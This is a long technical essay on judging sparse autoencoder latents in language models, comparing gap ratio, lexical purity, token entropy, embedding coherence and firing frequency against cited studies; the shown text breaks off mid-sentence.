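EleutherAI selected latents with at most 20 distinct tokens in the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent still fired. In a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 latents, a substantial share of those in the early layers passed this test, so they respond to the token regardless of the surrounding tokens. A similar search for latents that depend on a few specific preceding tokens found only a handful.

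Such tests can also contradict the published examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a latent at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia are mostly about the token "the". Judged by purity, it would look like a latent for that word. But a scan of the full vocabulary in short templates found 22 tokens that activate it, none of which appears in the 45 examples. They include "InThe" at 40.25, "inthe" at 29.00 and the Italian "Nei" at 21.75, so the latent seems to respond to "in the" in several languages. If these three values are the highest, the gap ratio is 0.28 when "InThe" and "inthe" count separately and 0.46 when they count as one, so whether the latent passes a threshold of 0.3 depends on how spelling variants are counted.

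### A survey of 3.9 million latents

Cho and colleagues applied the two measures to 3.9 million latents from Neuronpedia, covering six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. They used the top 20 activating tokens and required a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6. The top token also had to begin with a word boundary, normally a space, which was meant to exclude word fragments.

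They tested several thresholds on GPT-2 small. The clustering ratio in the table compares the similarity among the selected latents' decoder directions with the similarity among the remaining latents' decoder directions.

| Gap ratio at least | Purity at least | Complete-word rule | Latents selected | Share of all 294,912 | Explanation contains the top token | Clustering ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
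| 0.15 | 0.40 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% | 41% | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% | 52% | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 5,412 | 1.8% | 58% | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% | 61% | 3.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% | 64% | 4.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% | 81% | 5.2 |

Most of the selection comes from the complete-word rule, which removes 91% of the latents that pass both thresholds. The rule is rather crude. It would reject a latent whose strongest example is a word at the start of a line, because that word has no space in front of it. It can also accept a latent that fires on a fragment at the start of a word. Meng and colleagues found a latent that fires on the initial "gu" of unrelated words such as "guarana" and "gucci". If the tokenizer splits these words after "gu", the rule would treat "gu" as a complete word.

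The shares in the table differ from the published percentages. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48% for their chosen thresholds, which is the count from all 12 layers (364) divided by the number of latents in one layer. Layer 0 has 331 of these latents, or 1.35% of its total, and the other 11 layers have only 33 combined.

Cho and colleagues also report that single-token latents become less common in larger models, from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. I would not put much weight on this trend, because it has only three points and the figures may not be comparable. The 0.47% for all of Gemma-2-2B is lower than the 0.50% they give for its first layer alone, which is impossible if both figures use the same detector and are divided by the size of one layer.

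It isn't entirely clear how they computed purity either. With 20 slots, purity can only be a multiple of 0.05. Seven of their eight example latents have other values, such as 0.64 for "Parks" and 0.87 for "Manhattan", so either some lists must have been shorter or the calculation differs from the definition. Their code also merges inflected forms with a common stem. The top tokens of the "Parks" latent include "parking", which shares the stem but has a different meaning.

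The number of slots also affects how many latents meet the thresholds. In a newer export with only ten slots per latent, 164 latents in GPT-2 small met the same thresholds, compared with 364 in the original. Cho and colleagues caution that the two exports are not on a common scale.

### Do the explanations confirm the selection?

The explanation on Neuronpedia contains the top token for 64% of the selected latents and 8% of the others. This evidence is only partly independent of the activations, although Cho and colleagues call it independent, because the explanations come from a language model that has read the top activations. Some of the methods on Neuronpedia also give the model the peak token separately. If one word accounts for most of the top activations, the model will probably mention it.

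The check shows that the explainer still named the word when given the context, but it can't show that the latent responds only to that word. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written only from the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of the latent's weaker activity.

Literal matching also misses some correct cases. Meng and colleagues discuss one latent that always peaks on "forever" and another that always peaks on "lively". Neuronpedia explains them as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and "energetic social activities and atmospheres". Both would count as failures because neither explanation contains the word its latent peaks on, so the true agreement is probably higher than 64%.

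The comparison with 8% is a bigger problem, because an accurate explanation of latent B, "court reports", needn't contain its top token. The low figure therefore means only that single words rarely describe the remaining latents, not that those latents are less interpretable. Some of them surely are obscure. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B and found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the top examples of 155. A low purity doesn't distinguish latents like these from latents like B.

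The decoder directions are better evidence, since they play no part in the selection. A selected latent's direction has an average cosine of 0.67 with the model's embedding of its top token, compared with 0.39 for other latents. The output token that the direction promotes most is the same as the top token for 89% of selected latents, compared with 12% of others. So the selected latents seem to represent particular tokens. The clustering is weak despite the ratio of 4.7, because that ratio compares an average cosine of 0.103 with one of 0.022, and even directions with a cosine of 0.103 are nearly perpendicular.

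### Is the threshold conservative?

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative and support this with a null model of the gap ratios that would arise by chance. They divide a fixed total at random among 20 tokens, using a Dirichlet distribution, and find that the 99th percentile of the gap ratio is 0.77. A conservative threshold would be above most of the gap ratios that chance produces, but they take it as reassuring that their threshold of 0.3 is well below the 99th percentile.

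One can calculate how many random latents would pass. In the simplest version of the model, where all ways of dividing the total are equally likely, the probability that the gap ratio exceeds *g* is

P(gap ratio > *g*) = 2/(2 + *c*) · 3/(3 + *c*) · … · 20/(20 + *c*), where *c* = *g*/(1 − *g*)

For *g* = 0.3 this is about 35%. The 99th percentile in this version is about 0.68, so Cho and colleagues must have used a more uneven distribution, which would presumably let even more through.

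Raising the threshold to 0.77 isn't practical, because the gap ratios reported for Gemma Scope reach at most 0.76 and no latent there would pass. The null model may describe real latents poorly. The 20 strongest activations out of thousands tend to lie close together, and among the latents that Cho and colleagues classify as polysemantic, the tenth value is still about 65% of the first. A gap ratio of 0.3 could therefore be unusual in practice, but the null model provides no evidence of this. The purity threshold and, above all, the complete-word rule make the full set of criteria strict.

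### Why Llama Scope seemed to have none

In the Llama Scope SAEs, fewer than 0.01% of the latents passed the same thresholds, and the reported gap ratios reached only 0.17. Cho and colleagues attribute this to how the developers made these SAEs, training them with TopK and then converting them to JumpReLU, which changes the distribution of activations. This may be part of the explanation, but both rules leave large values unchanged, so it's not obvious why the conversion would shrink the difference between the top two activations. It's also possible that many latents in Llama Scope resemble A and respond so evenly to their word that the gap ratio is close to zero.

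Cho and colleagues therefore built a second detector that uses no activations. For each latent, it computes the cosine between the decoder direction and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. It calculates the gap ratio from the two highest cosines instead of the two highest activations. A latent qualifies if its gap ratio is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2, unless the matching token is whitespace or a special token. The detector has no purity threshold.

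This detector found 2,872 single-token latents in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.27% of the total. All of them fired on the predicted token at least once in 4,096 sequences of text. That is a fairly weak test, because a latent that fires on many words could also pass it.

The choice of detector greatly changes the comparison between SAE families. With the activation-based detector, single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama-3.1-8B. The decoder-based detector selects 0.55% of the Gemma Scope latents (3,759 of 688,128), only twice the share it selects in Llama Scope.

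The factor of two isn't a reliable estimate either. A latent has to be above the 99th percentile of its own layer, so the detector can never select more than about 1% of a layer, however many single-token latents there are. In layer 1 of Llama Scope it selected 328 of 32,768, which is the maximum. Cho and colleagues compared eight SAEs of equal size on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found a prevalence between 0.92% and 0.99% in six of them. They concluded that the activation rule makes little difference there, but the cap would produce nearly the same figures even if the rule mattered a lot.

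A fixed gap threshold is therefore unreliable across SAE families for someone working from published records. Ranking latents within one SAE is better, though it can't show which of two SAEs has more latents that fire narrowly.

### What happens when single-token latents are removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the model uses single-token latents. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activation and ran the rest of the model. They measured the change in the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) that the model gave the latent's token. As controls, they removed other, similarly active latents at the same positions.

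The experiment covered every available layer for seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in total. In 178 of them, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for the number of tests. The result was weakest for Gemma-3-1B with Gemma Scope, where the difference was significant in only 9 of 26 layers.

This evidence comes from latents that the decoder-based detector selected, so it doesn't directly validate the gap ratio and purity of top activations. The selection could also produce part of the effect, because removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding may lower that token's logit whatever the latent does. Cho and colleagues checked this at nine layers by using the most similarly aligned latents as controls. The difference remained significant at eight of them, but close matches were scarce. At layer 1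 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-token latent lowered the logit by 1.9 on average, compared with 1.3 for a control, even though the controls were much less aligned.

Most of the effects are also small. For Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the median change is −0.0024, which reduces the odds of the token by about 0.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B it is −0.37, which reduces the odds by about 31%. The logit is an odd measure for a latent that detects words in the input, because a model that has just read "river" is predicting the next token, which will rarely be "river" again.

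Removing a latent may also have little effect on how the model ranks the latent's token. Cho and colleagues removed latents and, at the layer of the removal, measured where each latent's token ranked among all possible output tokens. In Llama Scope, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96 to 98% of the latents, which suggests that other latents carry much of the same information. For Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62 to 71%.

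## How varied the strongest tokens are

Lexical purity depends only on the most common token. A latent with a purity of 0.5 over ten examples may respond to two tokens, as latent C does, or to one token and five unrelated others. Measures of variety can distinguish these cases because they use all the peak tokens.

### From a count to an entropy

An example's peak token is the one on which the latent activates most strongly. The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct peak tokens, *D*, among a latent's *K* examples. Dividing *D* by *K* gives a ratio that runs from 1/*K*, if every example has the same peak token, to 1, if no peak token repeats.

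Neither number takes into account how often each token occurs. Shannon entropy does:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log₂ *p*ᵥ, where *p*ᵥ = *n*ᵥ / *K*

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. *H* is 0 if all peaks fall on one token and log₂ *K* if all of them differ. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many equally common tokens would have the same entropy. Ecologists count the effective number of species in a habitat in the same way. For the three constructed latents, the measures are:

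| Latent | Distinct tokens | Distinct tokens / examples | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("river"), exact tokens | 2 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| A ("river"), case merged | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (cats and semicolons) | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| B (court reports) | 10 | 1 | 3.32 | 10 |

If "river" and "River" count separately, A and C have the same number of distinct tokens, even though A's second token appears only once. Entropy distinguishes A from C whether or not the two forms count separately. It also distinguishes C from a latent with an entropy of 2.16 bits that peaks five times on one token and once on each of five others.

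But entropy doesn't rank these latents by interpretability. C, the only one without a clear meaning, has a higher entropy than A and a lower one than B, so no single cut-off can remove C and keep both A and B. Removing a middle band wouldn't work either, because a latent that peaks five times on "film" and five times on "movie" has a clear meaning but also has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

Some researchers rescale the entropy. Ma and colleagues, for example, report a normalized activation entropy. The result depends on the divisor. Dividing by log₂ *K* gives 0.30 for C and 1 for B. Dividing by log₂ *D*, the highest entropy possible for the tokens that occur, gives 1 for both, because within each list every token is equally common.

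### Three distributions with the same name

"Token entropy" can refer to the entropy of any of three distributions. The one used above is the distribution of peak tokens, and I'll call its entropy peak entropy. I'll call the other two window entropy and corpus entropy.

Window entropy comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They add up a latent's activation separately for each token, over all the strongest examples that the explainer reads. The share of token *v* is

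*q*ᵥ = (activation summed over positions with token *v*) / (activation summed over all positions)

Corpus entropy comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They go through a held-out corpus and count every position where the latent is active, however weakly:

*π*ᵥ = (active positions with token *v*) / (all active positions)

The entropy formula is the same in both cases, with *q* or *π* in place of *p*. Gerasimov and colleagues use the natural logarithm, so dividing their values by 0.693 converts them to bits.

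| | Positions covered | Weight of a position | Highest possible value | Computable from stored examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak entropy | The peak of each top example | Equal | log₂ of the number of examples | Yes |
| Window entropy | All active positions in the top examples | Activation value | log₂ of the number of active positions | Yes |
| Corpus entropy | All active positions in a corpus | Equal | log₂ of the number of firings | No |

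All three would be about the same for A and C if their other firings resemble the top ones, but not for B. If all 60 active tokens in B's windows were different, and the values in each window fell off as they do in the strongest window, B's window entropy would be about 5.4 bits, or 42 effective tokens. The actual entropy would be lower because words such as "the" recur.

The differences can be much larger. For example, a latent might have ten windows, each with a value of 10 on the word "verdict" and a value of 1 on ten other tokens, with none of those other tokens repeated within or across windows. Its peak entropy is 0, because "verdict" is always the peak. Its window entropy is 4.3 bits, because "verdict" accounts for half of the activation. Counting active positions in the same windows, as corpus entropy does for a whole corpus, gives 6.5 bits. These entropies correspond to 1, 20 and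 89 effective tokens. None of them is wrong, but a study that reports "low token entropy" has to specify which measure it means.

Another variant, in *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), combines activation weights with a whole corpus, but it is applied to the neurons of language models with TopK built in, not to SAE latents. The paper describes the quantity behind its distribution as the neuron's mean response to a token, but the formula divides each token's summed activation by the length of the corpus, not by the number of times the token occurs, so the result is the token's share of the total activation.

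The choice between total activation and mean response matters for rare tokens. Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 on each of 10,000 occurrences of "the" and a value of 10 on each of 10 occurrences of "thee". By total activation, "the" has a share of 99%, because it is the word the neuron usually responds to in running text. By mean response, "thee" has a share of 91%, because the neuron responds to it ten times as strongly.

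The base of the logarithm matters just as much. Takahashi and colleagues report token entropies between 6 and 7 for their TopK models and write "log" without specifying the base. A value of 6.5 would mean 665 effective tokens with a natural logarithm, but 91 with base 2.

These values also depend on the text. For the same model and layer, Ma and colleagues generally measured a lower top-30 activation share on one collection of reasoning text, s1K, than on another, General Inquiry CoT. Part of the difference may come from which latents ranked highest on each collection, but comparisons of variety still need the same corpus as well as the same formula.

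### Ten examples are a small sample

Peak entropy can't exceed log₂ *K*, which is 3.32 bits for ten examples and 4.32 for twenty, so values from records of different lengths aren't comparable. The limit also makes it hard to distinguish latents that differ greatly in breadth. Ten random examples would contain no repeated word, and so have the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, 38% of the time for a latent that peaked equally often on 50 words and 96% of the time for one that peaked equally often on 1,000.

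Even below the ceiling, the estimate is too low on average. It is called the plug-in estimate because it treats the observed shares as the true ones. The function −*p* log *p* is concave, so random errors in the shares lower the average result. For a latent that peaks equally often on ten words, the true entropy is 3.32 bits, but ten independent examples give only 2.55 bits on average, because some words repeat and others never appear.

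The standard remedy is the Miller–Madow correction:

*H*_corrected = *H* + (*D* − 1) / (2*K* ln 2)

In the example with ten words, the correction raises the average to 2.95 bits, which removes about half of the error. For the constructed latents, it gives 0.54 bits for A with exact tokens, 1.07 for C and 3.97 for B. I wouldn't rely much on the value for B, because ten peaks without a repeat suggest that the latent has quite a few peak words but can't show whether it has 50 or 50,000.

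The correction also assumes that the examples are a random sample, but they are the strongest ones. Suppose a latent for colors reaches 10.0 on "red" and 9.5 on every other color. Its top ten windows may all peak on "red", which gives an entropy of 0. The correction then adds nothing, because *D* is 1.

Corpus entropy uses far more data, but its ceiling depends on how often the latent fires. With the firings estimated earlier, about 63 for C and 9,400 for B, the ceilings are 6.0 and 13.2 bits. Rare latents will therefore tend to look less varied than common ones, even if they are not. Gerasimov and colleagues use the plug-in estimate without a correction, so this could account for part of any difference they find between rare and common latents. One fix is to draw the same number of firings from each latent, say 50, before computing the entropy.

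### What counts as the same token

Spelling variants can raise the entropy a lot. If a latent for "river" peaks equally often on "river", "River" and the same two with a leading space, its entropy is 2 bits, twice that of C. A clear single-word latent can therefore look more varied than a polysemantic one.

Merging tokens that differ only in case or leading spaces, as Cho and colleagues do for purity, also works for entropy. It loses a few real distinctions, such as between "US" and "us" or "May" and "may". Merging inflected forms removes more spurious variety but also loses more real distinctions, such as between "Parks" and "parking".

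Stricter cleaning can erase the differences between punctuation marks. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) define string overlap as one minus the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens in a list. Before counting, they convert the tokens to lower case and delete all characters that don't belong to words, so a comma, a semicolon and a bracket all become the same empty string. With this cleaning applied to peak tokens, a latent that peaked on ten different punctuation marks would look like a latent for a single token.

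The tokenizer can also hide variety by splitting rare words. A latent for small towns might peak on the last piece of each name, and if that piece is often "ville", the latent's entropy will be low even though every town is different. Joining the pieces into whole words first would avoid this when the stored window contains the whole word.

Duplicate texts have the same effect on a larger scale. If B's ten windows were copies of one court notice, its peak entropy would fall from 3.32 bits to 0. Its window entropy would fall less, to about 2.1 bits with the activation values assumed earlier, because every copy still has six active tokens. A large gap between the two measures is not enough to identify copies, because the "verdict" latent has such a gap without any duplicate texts.

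### Synonyms, double meanings and noise

Entropy ignores what the tokens mean, even if spellings are merged perfectly. For several latents in Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng list the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most. For one latent at layer 27, these are "freezer" twice, once with a capital, and eight other words such as "ice", "chilled", "coldest" and "frozen". A person would immediately say that the latent is about cold, but with case merged, the entropy of the list is 3.12 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. Another latent promotes several spellings of "your" together with words for "your" or "you" in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, which no rule about capitals or endings would merge. These are promoted tokens, not peak tokens, but a list of peaks with the same words would have the same entropy.

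The opposite problem arises when one word has two senses. A latent that fires on "bank" in every context has a peak entropy of 0, and so does one that fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers. The second latent represents riverbanks rather than the word itself, but one has to read the surrounding text to see the difference.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, show a latent that fires on "wait" both where a text abandons one line of reasoning for another and where no reasoning takes place. If all its top examples came from worked solutions to math problems, a reader would probably conclude that the latent represents changing one's mind. An entropy of 0 would show only that the latent has a single peak word, but it would seem to confirm that the latent has a single meaning.

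Noisy latents are at the other end of the scale, next to topic latents. Heap and colleagues show examples from a latent at layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B whose active tokens include pieces of "in JDK", an unprintable character and pieces of a file path command. The explainer described it as "various types of punctuation and grammatical elements" that separate words or phrases. That description could fit a large part of any text. A latent like this might well have the same peak entropy as B.

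Random peaks could even have slightly lower entropy than B's. If two tokens picked at random from running text are identical 1% of the time, mostly because of commas and words such as "the", then ten random peaks, which form 45 pairs, contain 0.45 matches on average. One match lowers the entropy by 0.2 bits. B has no matches because it peaks on ten different words, so a reader who treated high entropy as a sign of noise would discard B before the noise.

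Heap and colleagues found that latents had high window entropy and poor explanations when random vectors replaced the word embeddings, but that a trained model also had latents with high entropy and good explanations. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether a latent tracks something abstract or nothing at all.

### Topic latents and their unexplained positions

B is an idealized topic latent. It is often unclear why a real one fires on one word of a passage and not on the next. Its strongest examples may all come from texts about the same subject, while the active positions within each text follow no visible pattern. The label "court reports" would then describe the texts but not where in them the latent fires. One could reasonably object that such a label does not really explain the latent.

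A possible reason is that an ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, even though the subject of a passage is equally present at all of its tokens. If training includes a penalty on activation, the penalty applies at every position, so training may favor activating a latent for the subject only where this improves the reconstruction most. TopK has no such penalty, but the latent still has to be among the *k* strongest at each token. It will probably be inactive wherever latents for the particular word or its grammar are stronger.

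If this is right, the peak tokens of a topic latent are partly accidental. Their variety would depend on where the sparse code happens to include the latent, as well as on how many words belong to the topic. For the same reason, the latent would appear to cover fewer token positions than its topic does.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) support parts of this account in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that ordinary SAEs tend to find noisy latents tied to particular tokens because training ignores the order of the text. They set aside 20% of the latents for content that should persist through a passage, and add a term to the training objective that encourages these latents' activations to be similar at adjacent tokens and different between unrelated texts.

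They then joined three passages: Latin from Newton's *Principia*, an exam question on genetics and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The most active latents in the new SAE changed mainly at the boundaries between passages. In a comparison SAE without the extra term, they changed at almost every token.

The extra term encourages smooth activity, so this result alone isn't very surprising. Better evidence is that, on exam questions in many subjects, the activations of the set-aside latents clustered by subject, although training never used subject labels. Those of the comparison SAE clustered mostly by part of speech. This suggests that the model's activations carry steady information about the topic, and that ordinary SAEs pick it up only irregularly.

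In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues average a model's activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and give the SAE only the average. One version of the SAE reconstructs this average, and another predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document. They train these and two token-level SAEs, each with 65,536 latents, on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base using the same billion tokens.

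To see how many latents represented something beyond surface wording, the researchers sampled 1,000 from each SAE and looked at ten strong contexts per latent, each from a different document. A latent passed if at least six contexts shared a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. In the SAE that reconstructs chunk averages, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary token-level SAE. With samples this large, chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

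The chunk-level latents also depended less on cue words. With those words removed from the text, they found 66% of the passages where the reasoning changes course, while each token-level SAE found fewer than 5%. These figures measure recall, which doesn't count false alarms, so they only partly show how well the detection works.

These results answer the objection about positions only indirectly. A chunk-level latent has one value for the whole chunk, so it has no positions to explain, but this doesn't show why a token-level latent fires where it does. A chunk-level latent also has no peak token, so its peak entropy is undefined. The 17.2% figure is perhaps more relevant to existing records. Roughly one in six latents in the ordinary SAE had a meaning that went beyond wording, even if the exact positions where they fired remained unexplained.

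### Comparing the meanings of the peak tokens

Entropy measures how many different tokens there are, but B differs from noise in whether those tokens have something in common. Word embeddings offer a cheap way to check this. A model's embedding table holds one vector for each vocabulary item, and related words tend to have similar vectors. For a list of *k* tokens with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, one can compute

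*S* = average of cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) over all pairs *i* < *j*

Liu and Deng apply this measure to the ten tokens that a latent's weights favor, and combine it with two others. One is the average similarity in spelling, based on how many letters one has to change to turn one token into another. The other is the entropy of the latent's scores over its top 100 tokens. They count a latent as semantic if it does better on all three than the median latent at a reference layer.

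To test this rule, they showed Llama 3 70B the top five tokens of each latent and asked whether the tokens express one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed closely with the rule, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test left out the doubtful cases, latents that passed only one or two of the three criteria, so agreement over all latents would presumably be lower.

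It also isn't clear that embeddings measure meaning more than spelling. The latent about cold has an average cosine of 0.42. Another latent from the same layer, which promotes "ex", "Ex", "EX", "exc" and similar fragments, is more coherent by this measure, with an average of 0.48.

Peak tokens can repeat, and repeats inflate their average cosine. Suppose "cat" and the semicolon have a cosine of 0.1, and B's ten court words average 0.3. In C's list, 20 of the 45 pairs match a token with its own copy, with a cosine of 1, so the average is 0.5 and C looks more coherent than B. Counting each distinct token only once lowers C's average to 0.1 and leaves B's at 0.3. A then has one token and no pairs, but its entropy of 0 already identifies it as a single-token latent. With this rule, entropy and average cosine together would separate the three constructed latents from one another, and B from noise.

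Takahashi and colleagues use the same cosines to compute a different measure, which they call semantic entropy. They select the tokens to which a neuron responds strongly, sort the cosines of all pairs into 1,000 bins, weight each pair by how common its two tokens are, and compute the entropy of the histogram. They interpret low entropy as a sign that the tokens are related in meaning.

But the entropy of a histogram measures how spread out the cosines are, not how high they are. Suppose three equally common, unrelated tokens have pairwise cosines that all fall into the same bin near 0.05. Their semantic entropy is 0, excluding each token's pair with itself. Three related tokens with cosines of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so they look less coherent. Takahashi and colleagues did use low values to find neurons that could steer text toward work, numbers, history or science.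 However, they show only one neuron per topic and chose the labels by hand after looking at the tokens, which is too little evidence to validate the measure.

A measure based on a fixed embedding table cannot separate the two senses of "bank", since both have the same vector. It would also give a low score to a latent that fires on the first word of every quotation, because those words have nothing in common except their position. In both cases the missing information is in the context, and embedding whole passages, as Paulo and Belrose do, captures some of it.

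*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares examples by the other latents active on them, without a separate embedding model. Two examples count as similar if they share many active latents and each has few that the other lacks. The method was developed for images, but on text it could in principle distinguish the river and financial senses of "bank", because different latents would be active around the word. It depends on those other latents being meaningful, and computing their activations requires running the model and the SAE again.

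## How often a latent fires

Firing frequency is the simplest of the three measures. It ignores which tokens a latent fires on and how strongly, and counts only how many there are. In a corpus of *N* tokens, the frequency of latent *i* is

*f*ᵢ = (number of tokens where *z*ᵢ > 0) / *N*

Neuronpedia records the share of sampled tokens on which a latent fires as its density, which can't be worked out from the strongest examples. A latent D could have the same ten windows as latent A, with the same activation values, and also fire with a value of 1 on closing brackets in computer code. If such brackets make up 2% of the sample, D has a density of about 2%, a thousand times that of A. None of the windows contains code, so these extra firings don't appear in them. The windows establish only that each latent has a density of at least 0.0003%, which is ten firings in a sample of 3.1 million tokens.

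Frequency also can't separate A from C, so any cut-off that removes the mixture of cats and semicolons also removes "river".

### How precise a published density is

The earlier estimates were 63 firings for A and C and 9,400 for B, in Llama Scope's sample of 3,145,728 tokens. If firings were independent of each other, a count of *n* would have a standard error of about √*n*, which is 8 firings (13%) for A and 97 firings (1%) for B.

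A latent that never fires in a sample of size *N* may still fire on other inputs. If its true frequency is *f*, the probability that it never fires in the sample is about e^(−*fN*), which drops below 5% once *fN* exceeds 3. The 95% upper limit on its frequency is therefore 3/*N*, or about one in a million here.

In practice, firings cluster within texts. A text that mentions a river once will probably mention it again, and a court report is about a court throughout. The precision then depends more on the number of separate texts than on the number of firings. If A fires three times in each prompt where it fires, its 63 firings come from 21 prompts. If B fires on 6 of every 17 tokens throughout a prompt, as it does in its windows, it fires 45 times per prompt, and its 9,400 firings come from about 209 prompts. The standard errors then rise to 22% for A and 7% for B.

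| | A or C | B | A topic latent that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings in the sample | 63 | 9,400 | 0 |
| 95% range for the density, independent firings | 0.0015% to 0.0026% | 0.294% to 0.306% | up to 0.0001% |
| 95% range, clustered firings | 0.0012% to 0.0031% | 0.26% to 0.34% | up to 0.0043% |

The last column is based on an assumed 45 firings per prompt, the same as for B. Under that assumption, a topic latent that never fires in the sample could still be twice as frequent as A.

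Rounding adds an error of about the same size for rare latents. The Llama Scope record gives the density to three decimals, as 0.027%. At that precision, 0.002% could mean anywhere from 48 to 78 firings, and a latent with 15 firings would appear as 0.000%. These errors matter when comparing two rare latents, but not much when ranking all latents, because densities range from less than 0.001% to more than 10%.

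### What the count depends on

The choice of text can change a latent's measured density more than sampling error does. Paulo and colleagues counted firings over 10 million tokens for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, and recorded how many latents fired at most 200 times. That limit is a density of 0.002%, the same as latent A's.

| SAE size | Corpus | Tokens per prompt | At most 200 firings | No firings |
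|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 latents | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 latents | RedPajama | 256 | about 10% | – |

Paulo and colleagues consider the Pile closer to the SAEs' training text, and only half as many latents fire rarely on it. Longer prompts also make some silent latents fire, perhaps because these latents respond to things that build up over a long text. Neuronpedia's prompts for Llama Scope have 128 tokens, so some latents that look dead on the site may fire with more context.

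Paulo and colleagues infer from the last row that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data. Part of the difference may come simply from the number of latents. The frequencies of all latents in an SAE add up to *L*₀, the average number of latents active per token, so the mean frequency is *L*₀/*m*. With 50 active latents per token, the mean is 0.31% in an SAE with 16,384 latents and 0.04% in one with 131,072. More latents will therefore usually fall below a fixed limit of 200 firings in the larger SAE, whatever they have learned. Latent B, at 0.3%, would be average in the smaller SAE but about eight times as frequent as the average in the larger one. Percentiles within each SAE are therefore safer than raw frequencies for comparing latents across SAEs.

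The count also needs a rule for faint activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, count a token only if its activation reaches a fixed threshold ε. In B's strongest window, a threshold of 1 would exclude the weakest of the six active tokens, which has a value of 0.1. If the threshold excluded one-sixth of B's active tokens overall, B's density would fall from 0.3% to 0.25%. However, the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can lift more tokens above ε. Counting every activation above zero avoids this problem but gives the faintest activations the same weight as the strongest.

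The special token at the start of a text can have a larger effect than either rule. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on this token when they wrote explanations for Gemma, because they had learned that the SAEs were not trained on it. If A also fired on every start token, it would gain one firing per prompt. With 128-token prompts, its density would rise from 0.002% to 0.78%, which is more than B's. With 1,024-token prompts, it would rise to only about 0.1%. A density close to one divided by the prompt length is therefore a reason to check whether the sample included the start token.

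### Why rare latents might be easier to interpret

The case for frequency as a proxy can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Anything a person can name in a few words, such as rivers or court reports, occurs on a small share of tokens.
2. A latent with one clear meaning fires where that thing occurs and nowhere else, so it fires rarely.
3. A latent that fires often must therefore respond to several things, or to something too vague to name.
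4. So the less often a latent fires, the more likely it is to have a clear meaning.

Some latents that fire often are still easy to interpret. The word "the" makes up several percent of the tokens in ordinary English text, and nouns make up far more. A latent that fired on every "the" would be both common and clear. How often a single-token latent fires depends on how common its token is, not on how clear the latent is.

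Even if every clear latent were rare, and every frequent latent therefore unclear, a rare latent could still be either. C, for example, is rare because cats and this use of semicolons are both rare. At best, the argument justifies an upper cut-off, perhaps around 10%, but it gives no reason to prefer a latent at 0.002% to one at 0.3%.

There is also a reason to expect the very rarest latents to be worse. Training mostly adjusts a latent's weights on tokens where the latent is active, so a very rare latent learns from few examples. (Whether a second training run would produce the same rare latents is a separate question.)

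### Frequent latents tend to score lower

The most direct evidence for the argument comes from a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They scored the explanations by rank correlation, using a variant of simulation in which the judge estimates one value per sequence. At every sparsity level they tried, the average score fell as firing frequency rose.

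Smith and colleagues also explain why an SAE that should be sparse has frequent latents at all. The usual penalty on *L*₀ controls only the mean frequency. Two latents at 5% each cost exactly as much as one at 9.9% and one at 0.1%, so training will accept a very frequent latent if it helps the reconstruction. They added a quadratic term, which makes the penalty proportional to

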